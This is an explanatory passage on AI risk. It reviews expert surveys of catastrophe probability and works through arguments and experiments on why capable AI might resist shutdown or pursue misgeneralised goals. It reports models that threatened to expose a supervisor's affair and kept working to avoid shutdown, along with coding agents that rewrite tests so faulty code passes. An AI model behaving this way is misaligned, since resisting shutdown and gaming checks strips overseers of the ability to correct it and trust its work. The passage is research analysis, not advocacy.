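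The 21.5% isn't comparable with the extinction figures either, because Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Many participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had put themselves forward. People who study a particular risk may overestimate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys 339 experts it chose from industry, academia and policy for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

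The panel's ninth survey ran in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. As likely causes, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and malfunctions in which AI introduces errors into critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, along with transport accidents.

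The institute then asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Each forecast depended on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
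|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts therefore expect greater capability to make the risk five times as high over the century, even though more capable systems usually make fewer mistakes. This is the clearest evidence in any of the surveys that capability itself worries experts. Forecasters wrote that faster progress would leave society and government less time to adapt, which could make any of the hospital's four problems worse. The numbers do not divide the added risk between misaligned AI and people using better tools.

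These experts fear a catastrophe, but they are still generally optimistic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous survey, 57.5% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Smaller polls and weaker samples

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 replies, about a fifth of them from students. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the finding that 77% of respondents, when asked to choose, gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. They also quote the finding that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This second result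 may help explain low concern in some surveys, because people who do not expect very capable AI soon have less reason to fear it.

By October 2026, the online publication Cybernews had surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 52.4% thought it would still take a fundamental breakthrough. Among respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found this somewhat plausible.

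Those answers suggest considerable alarm about capability. But when Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that both came ahead of alignment. More than four in ten still gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. As in the larger surveys, researchers rank human misuse first but give a substantial probability to a much worse outcome.

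With 103 respondents, chance alone could move a percentage by almost 10 points in either direction, even if Cybernews had drawn them at random. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic experts in November 2026, and the margin for a sample of that size is about 14 points. Cybernews also ran its survey during a public argument about extinction, which may have affected the answers.

The highest median comes from the most clearly self-selected group. In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders gave existential risk a median probability of 25% in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about today's harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". Another commenter agreed in reply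 that the survey understates the range of opinion. The 25% reflects what the leaders of one movement believe and is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

| Survey | Who answered | Recruitment | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (from Portfolio) | 1,580 researchers | Emails to authors from six leading venues | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
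| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 researchers | Emails to randomly chosen authors of online papers | The one thing that worries you most | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 experts | Emails, mostly to conference authors | Agreement with nine statements | 77% say researchers should be concerned, 35% that we can always turn AI off |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 people, a fifth of them students | Open to the association's community | Priorities for AI research | 77% put acceptable risk before pursuing AGI |
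| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts on AI risks | Invitations, referrals and volunteers | Severity of 24 risks by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities: 21.5% chance of catastrophe |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts from a panel of 339 | Chosen by the institute | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Cybernews, October 2026 (from Alliancy) | 103 researchers | Online, among authors of AI papers | Main danger of the next ten years | Malicious use 37.9%, economic and political effects 28.2% |
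| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | People active in the AI safety movement | Chance of existential catastrophe | Median 25% |

The safety leaders, Cybernews and Field samples are the weakest guides to what AI researchers in general think. Safety leaders are unrepresentative almost by definition, and the other two samples are very small. The AAAI survey is larger, but its participants volunteered. AI Impacts and UCL used a much better method, contacting tens of thousands of researchers directly, but about nine in ten never replied.

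### Signed statements and personal estimates

In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

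Hinton and Bengio also signed an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 sentence, which named an outcome without specifying its cause, the 2025 statement named a level of capability, and the ban would apply even if no system had yet malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone. Its signatories do not necessarily think that capability is dangerous on its own, because the condition about control suggests that many of them fear losing control of superintelligence.

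Signatures are a different kind of evidence from survey answers. They show that eminent people are willing to be associated with a claim, which matters if the public has heard that only cranks believe it. But nobody records how many people read a statement and declined to sign. A signature also doesn't show how worried someone is, since a person who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could sign the 2023 statement as sincerely as one who thinks it has a 50% chance.

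Some researchers' personal estimates of the danger from AI became very public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, publicly supported his concern and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records this along with two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years.

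Ranking these three numbers would be a mistake because they are estimates of different things. Irving gave no time limit in the statement cited. Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thought that assumption had an even chance of being true, his overall estimate could be as low as 35%, and if he thought regulation was very likely, it could be far lower.

Even so, Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the typical expert's. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave human extinction more than twice that probability, in less than half the time. He may know things outsiders do not, since people at the leading companies work with systems before anyone else sees them. But people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to say so during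 a controversy, so the estimates reported in newspapers are not a fair sample even of company staff.

Even experts disagree widely. Field cites estimates from two computer scientists, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and less than 1% from Yann LeCun.

### Are the percentages unscientific?

Such wide disagreement raises the question of whether the numbers mean anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, says people often discuss the risk of extinction without quantifiable evidence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports her remarks from an article in WIRED. Researchers have no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate the risk, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires.

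O'Donovan and colleagues make a related objection to the AI Impacts survey. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The objection about hidden uncertainty and division is only partly fair, because AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers as well as the median, and the spread is very wide. The objection about special access is harder to answer, since building AI systems does not obviously make someone good at predicting what societies will do with them.

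Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up AI or regulate it is already guessing how large the harms and benefits will be, even if it never writes down a number. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models, but where none exist, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good argument for asking researchers, but it does not show that their answers are accurate.

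A partial remedy is to check the same people's forecasts of things that will happen soon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than seven months of the year remained, so the experts had probably underestimated how quickly AI would improve. One missed forecast about software is not direct evidence about their estimates of catastrophe. But if they also underestimate the chance of rapid progress, the higher row of their risk estimates deserves more attention than they would give it.

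Comparisons between one person's answers are more useful than the answers themselves. Someone who has no idea whether the risk is 1% or 10% may still have good reasons to think it rises as AI becomes more capable, and a critic can examine those reasons without accepting either number.

Khlaaf would rather see rigorous evaluation of specific technical dangers. For example, she fears that unreliable models used to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. This is a fear of malfunction, and it suits her standard of evidence because engineers can measure how often a model makes mistakes before they use it in a reactor. They cannot test a system this way if it might behave well only during testing.

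## Why a machine that works as designed might resist being switched off

If an AI system behaves badly, the obvious remedy is to turn it off. About a third of the experts in Severin Field's survey thought people would always be able to do so, but half expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since 2008 that a machine could resist shutdown without fearing death, simply because it is good at its job.

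In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. It has this incentive even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence and no part of it has broken.

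A less capable robot would be safer because it would be less able to protect its off switch. To protect the switch, a robot needs a model of the world that includes the switch, the people who might press it, and the fact that being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee. It must also be able to disable the switch or keep people from pressing it.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, named this the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine could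 therefore devote itself to calculating the digits of pi.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning without grasping that its goal is pointless or that hurting people is wrong, even though there may well be moral facts that any fully rational being would act on. He claims only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that bad goals are likely.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that different final goals lead to the same sub-goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom argues that staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources would all help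 with a wide range of goals. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and we wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though they do it to save trouble later.

A machine does not always have a strong reason to keep itself running. If its goal will be settled in the next five minutes, it has little reason to stay on after that. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular computer, although it would still have a reason to stop people from changing its goal. But a machine with a modest goal may still keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for the resources,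 it has no reason to stop.

A machine's resistance to being switched off would matter little if its goal were exactly right, so the argument also assumes that people specify goals imperfectly, as the hospital's managers did when they mentioned costs and not care. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, "but it's not ground truth". Developers of modern AI face a further difficulty because they train their systems instead of writing the goals down, and a trained system can learn a goal that nobody intended.

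A more capable agent achieves its goals more fully. Bostrom argues that it is also more likely to notice that staying on would help, and to find a way to stay on that its designers did not think of. If the goal is slightly wrong, people will at some point want to correct the machine or turn it off, and the goal gives the machine a reason to prevent that.

But an agent with a reason to resist shutdown will not necessarily resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), David Thorstad points out that an agent may have many final goals. Staying on might help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so we cannot predict what the agent will do without knowing how it weighs them. He adds that human extinction would be a great setback for many goals. The objection does not apply to the coffee robot, but only because Russell gave it a single goal. The premises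 show that designers have to prevent resistance to shutdown, but not that preventing it is difficult.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some critics think that people fear power-hungry machines because they treat machines like people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tested this suspicion mathematically using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

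Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is "switched off". If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is then the best outcome for one goal in ten, and the optimal policy avoids it for the other nine. The general proof uses the same symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another final state produces a function that makes shutdown worth avoiding. Because there are usually many other states to swap with, most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions look nothing like the game's scoring system, but most still make it better not to let a ghost eat you straight away, because the "game over" screen is only one of thousands of possible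 endings.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and with ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11. An agent has more power when it has more options, so it loses power if it is switched off and left with none.

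The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's policy is optimal. Trained systems rarely achieve this in complicated environments.
- The agent can see the whole state of a finite world, and that world has the right symmetries.
- In the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so it loses nothing by taking a long detour to stay on.
- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, with every shuffle counted equally.

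The assumption about shuffling is the hardest to accept, because developers do not pick goals at random. A sensible designer could give the coffee robot a high reward for being off once the coffee has arrived. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies that are only nearly optimal.

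The theorems are a good response to the objection about treating machines like people, because they derive the incentive from the structure of the environment without appealing to instincts. They are much weaker as a forecast, because they describe what would be best for an agent with an arbitrary goal, not what training produces.

A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley deals with the off switch more directly. In his 2024 model, which Thorstad describes, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if no one presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Only an agent with no preference either way has no reason to interfere.

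One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. A designer might try to build a machine that does care about the tampering. Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but not once it has been told to stop. A machine might likewise prefer to continue its work unless someone asks it to shut down.

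### Which machines the argument applies to

Pac-Man agents and coffee robots are toy cases. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of real system that could make the argument important. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, gives three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
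- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

A system can meet some of these conditions without the others. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but its model of the world contains only the board, so it cannot plan to stop people from unplugging it, however well it plays. A system passes Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness if it could predict the results of trying to prevent its own shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could.

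All three conditions concern what a system can do, but the danger also depends on its goals. Carlsmith breaks his case into six claims about the period up to 2070. The first two are that building such systems will become possible and affordable, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power because of problems with their objectives, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

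Carlsmith also considers this danger different from an ordinary malfunction because a capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown can be terrible, but it is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, and it cannot outwit the people cleaning it up. Systems that do not seek power can still do a lot of harm, he writes, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they will not resist when people step in.

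### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, suggests that designers could build a coffee robot that leaves its switch alone by making it unsure of what people want. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

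Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's choice whether to use it gives the robot information about what the human wants.

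People make mistakes, though. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is 0.4, this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

The result changes with the robot's confidence. The figures below use the same payoffs of +10 and −10.

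| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Russell's original coffee robot is in this position because it is certain that the coffee matters more than anything else.

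A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. Ignoring people becomes a problem when the robot is more confident than it should be. This may be harder to avoid with more capable machines, because people will be worse at judging their plans. The hospital's board, for example, could no longer tell whether closing a ward was wise. An agent built like the robot in the game would have little reason to wait for the board's opinion, and if it had misunderstood what the hospital wanted, nobody would be able to correct it.

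Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem either, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this trade-off gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

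The game also depends on designers being able to give a robot the aim of serving people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* notes that nobody knows of a procedure for giving a powerful AI system any specific goal. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have shown that a highly competent machine need not resist shutdown, but they haven't shown how to build one that doesn't.

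### Objections to the larger argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists many gaps in the case for expecting catastrophe. One of her main doubts is whether useful AI systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as that case requires. A perfect maximiser takes every opportunity to advance its goal, but no physical system can do the necessary calculations, and many systems may not come close. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without ever searching for new ways to do so, let alone protecting its off switch. If relentless machines cause trouble, customers have a reason to prefer robots like this one. AI Impacts similarly argues that an ordinary horse, which has goals of a sort, is probably worth more than one that zealously optimised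 for something.

Defenders of the argument reply that this depends on how hard the task is. Driving across town doesn't require a new strategy, but people will also want AI to do things nobody can do yet, such as preventing all diseases. To succeed, a system must find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those could involve gaining resources or manipulating people. Competition can also make familiar tasks harder, such as winning an election when the other party has a powerful AI placing its advertisements.

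This reply seems right about what kinds of AI people are likely to want. Grace wrote three months before ChatGPT's release, and she described one possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks. But an agent that finds a clever way to cure a disease need not use every clever method available, so her distinction between having a goal and pursuing it at any cost still holds.

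Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. People's values differ, and a future run by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one run by another person. She compares learning values to learning faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, because they learn from many examples.

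Whether she is right depends on what "small" means. Suppose every possible outcome has a true score from 0 to 100, and the machine's score for each is wrong by at most 1 point. The outcome it chose would then be at most 2 points worse than the best available, which would be fine. But a machine could score almost every outcome perfectly and give one terrible outcome a score of 200. For example, if people trained it by approving of results that looked good, it might give its highest score to an outcome in which someone had tampered with the cameras so that everything *looked* good. A weak system might never come across that outcome, but one that is very good at searching for high scores would tend to find and choose it, so the same error becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

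The comparison with faces supports Grace's point better for AI that imitates people than for AI that searches for results better than any person has achieved. Generating a typical face means imitating examples, but when researchers search for the image that a face-recognition system rates most highly, they tend to get something that isn't a face at all.

Grace's remaining objections concern what intelligence can accomplish. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, mostly because the American can use knowledge that other people built up and lives among people who cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace adds that corporations also have goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do far more than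 any individual, yet we do not usually expect them to end humanity. For most goals, she thinks, trying to take over the world would take an absurd amount of effort and resources, and she gives the example of her own goals, including romance, which she has spent a lot of time pursuing with very little of it spent seeking power over the world.

Defenders answer that companies will keep improving AI past the level of one clever person, whereas corporations can only be as capable as groups of people who often disagree. But the level of capability needed to overpower humanity may also rise, as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to monitor others. Similarly, a modern soldier could defeat a crowd of ancient ones but can't take over a modern country alone. Much then depends on whether AI systems would cooperate against people, which nobody knows.

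The objection about effort is stronger against stories of world conquest than against the story of the coffee robot. Taking over the world would require a great deal of effort and resources, but disabling an off switch might take one line of code, so it could be worthwhile even for an agent with a modest goal. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

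### Shutdown experiments on language models

Until recently, nobody could test any of this on a system that understood what an off switch was. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran such tests on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, a model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In another, researchers gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some of the most capable models usually found a way to keep working. Telling them to allow the shutdown greatly reduced this behaviour in most cases, but did not always end it.

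These results make it harder to claim that AI will never resist shutdown unless someone programs it to. Thorstad accepts that some current systems do resist in some situations, and does not expect opponents of the larger argument to deny it. He doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the results. The maths experiment involved no serious harm and tested a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. When a team at Google DeepMind gave three leading models a clearer explanation of how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

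The effect of clearer instructions suggests a more mundane explanation than instrumental convergence. The researchers had told the models to finish a list of problems, and a model that kept going may simply have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions took priority. That would be closer to an ordinary mistake, which better models should make less often. But if a model kept going because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, it would be acting like the coffee robot on a small scale, and greater skill would make the problem worse. In either case the model would solve the next maths problem, so researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from that behaviour alone. They need to know what goal, if any, the training has produced, and how consistently the model pursues it.

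## Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal and erratic error: two experiments

An experiment with a simple video game shows that training can produce a skilled agent with a goal nobody intended. Another measures how consistent language models' errors are, and suggests that many failures serve no goal. Greater skill will make future AI's failures worse if they resemble the game agent's, but they will look more like ordinary accidents if they resemble the language models'.

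### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

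The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That was only slightly better than a crude program that just ran and jumped to the right, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels because the coin was often in its way. In one level the trained agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. The success rates are not comparable with those in the original experiment, which used a different baseline. There, too, the agent missed the coin somewhat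 less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin may have had a little influence.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin wherever it was, and more random levels helped further. But this remedy requires designers to know which two goals the agent might confuse. It also worked less well in a maze game, where an agent learned to go to the top right corner instead of looking for a piece of cheese. That agent kept relying on location until the researchers let the cheese appear in quite a large area around the corner during training.

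### Why this is a failure of goal and not of skill

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can fail because its skills no longer work. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that may die or get stuck when the game's contrast is altered. Better training in reading the picture would help it. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This happened to the agent that ran past the coin, and better jumping would only have got it to the wall sooner.

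Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas one whose skills have failed can only cause accidents. Those accidents can still be very bad if the agent is running something like a power station.

They also proposed a mathematical test for telling the failures apart. It uses an agent's path to calculate how likely it is that the agent was heading for a target rather than following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tried the test on paths they had constructed on a small grid. A path to the place where the target used to be got a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The path of an agent that had memorised one route, and wandered at random when it started somewhere else, got less than 7%. The calculation quickly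 becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from what the agent did.

One follow-up shows how uncertain that inference can be. The team made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Yet the part of the system that estimates the agent's prospects gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The agent behaved as if its goal were to go right, but we shouldn't imagine that it contains anything like an instruction to do so.

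In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. In the theoretical argument about gathering resources, agents gather them because they help with some further goal, whereas this agent kept gathering keys after they had stopped helping.

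### Goal misgeneralisation in language models

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any system that learns, with or without reinforcement learning. They added the condition that the system must still be capable of doing what its designers intended, because otherwise it fails for lack of skill.

In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe its own penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually earns a score of about zero in this game, so the agent did worse when its skills were intact.

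Their clearest example in a language model involves Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. They then gave it the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. Gopher asked, "What's 6?", and after getting an answer it correctly replied 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask a question first.

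A more serious case is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned from innocent questions that it should always be informative, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice like this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this second kind of problem goal misspecification, meaning that the objective used in training does not capture what people want. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is more surprising because its reward was exactly right, so misspecification cannot explain it.

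Many later failures of language models look more like misspecification. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of coding agents that rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes. It explains some invented facts the same way. Training rewards a guess that turns out to be right but doesn't reward saying "I don't know", so the model learns to guess. A mistake that looks stupid to a user may therefore be behavior that training rewarded.

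The post compares two military drones that might shoot a child. One cannot aim. The other aims well, but all the soldiers in its training data wore hats, so it shoots anyone in a hat. Better aim would make the first drone safer but the second deadlier. The hospital's careless agent and its misaligned one differed in the same way. A reader of the post objects that if every unwanted behaviour counts as misalignment, the word no longer identifies a special risk. That objection is reasonable for the invented facts, but it applies less to the rewritten test, because a better programmer with the same goal could hide the change more effectively.

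None of these examples shows how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to produce it. Looking ahead, they warn that training data always leaves many features of the world unchanged, such as the absence of a world war, and developers cannot vary all of them as easily as the position of a coin.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

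The CoinRun agent made the same mistake repeatedly. People who use language models often see less consistent errors. A model asked the same question several times may give a good answer, then a bad one, then a different bad one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a model's error is erratic in this way. They did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic.

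Their method uses a standard piece of statistics. Suppose the true answer to a question is 0 and a model answers it four times. Its error is the average of the squared distances from 0, and this divides into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

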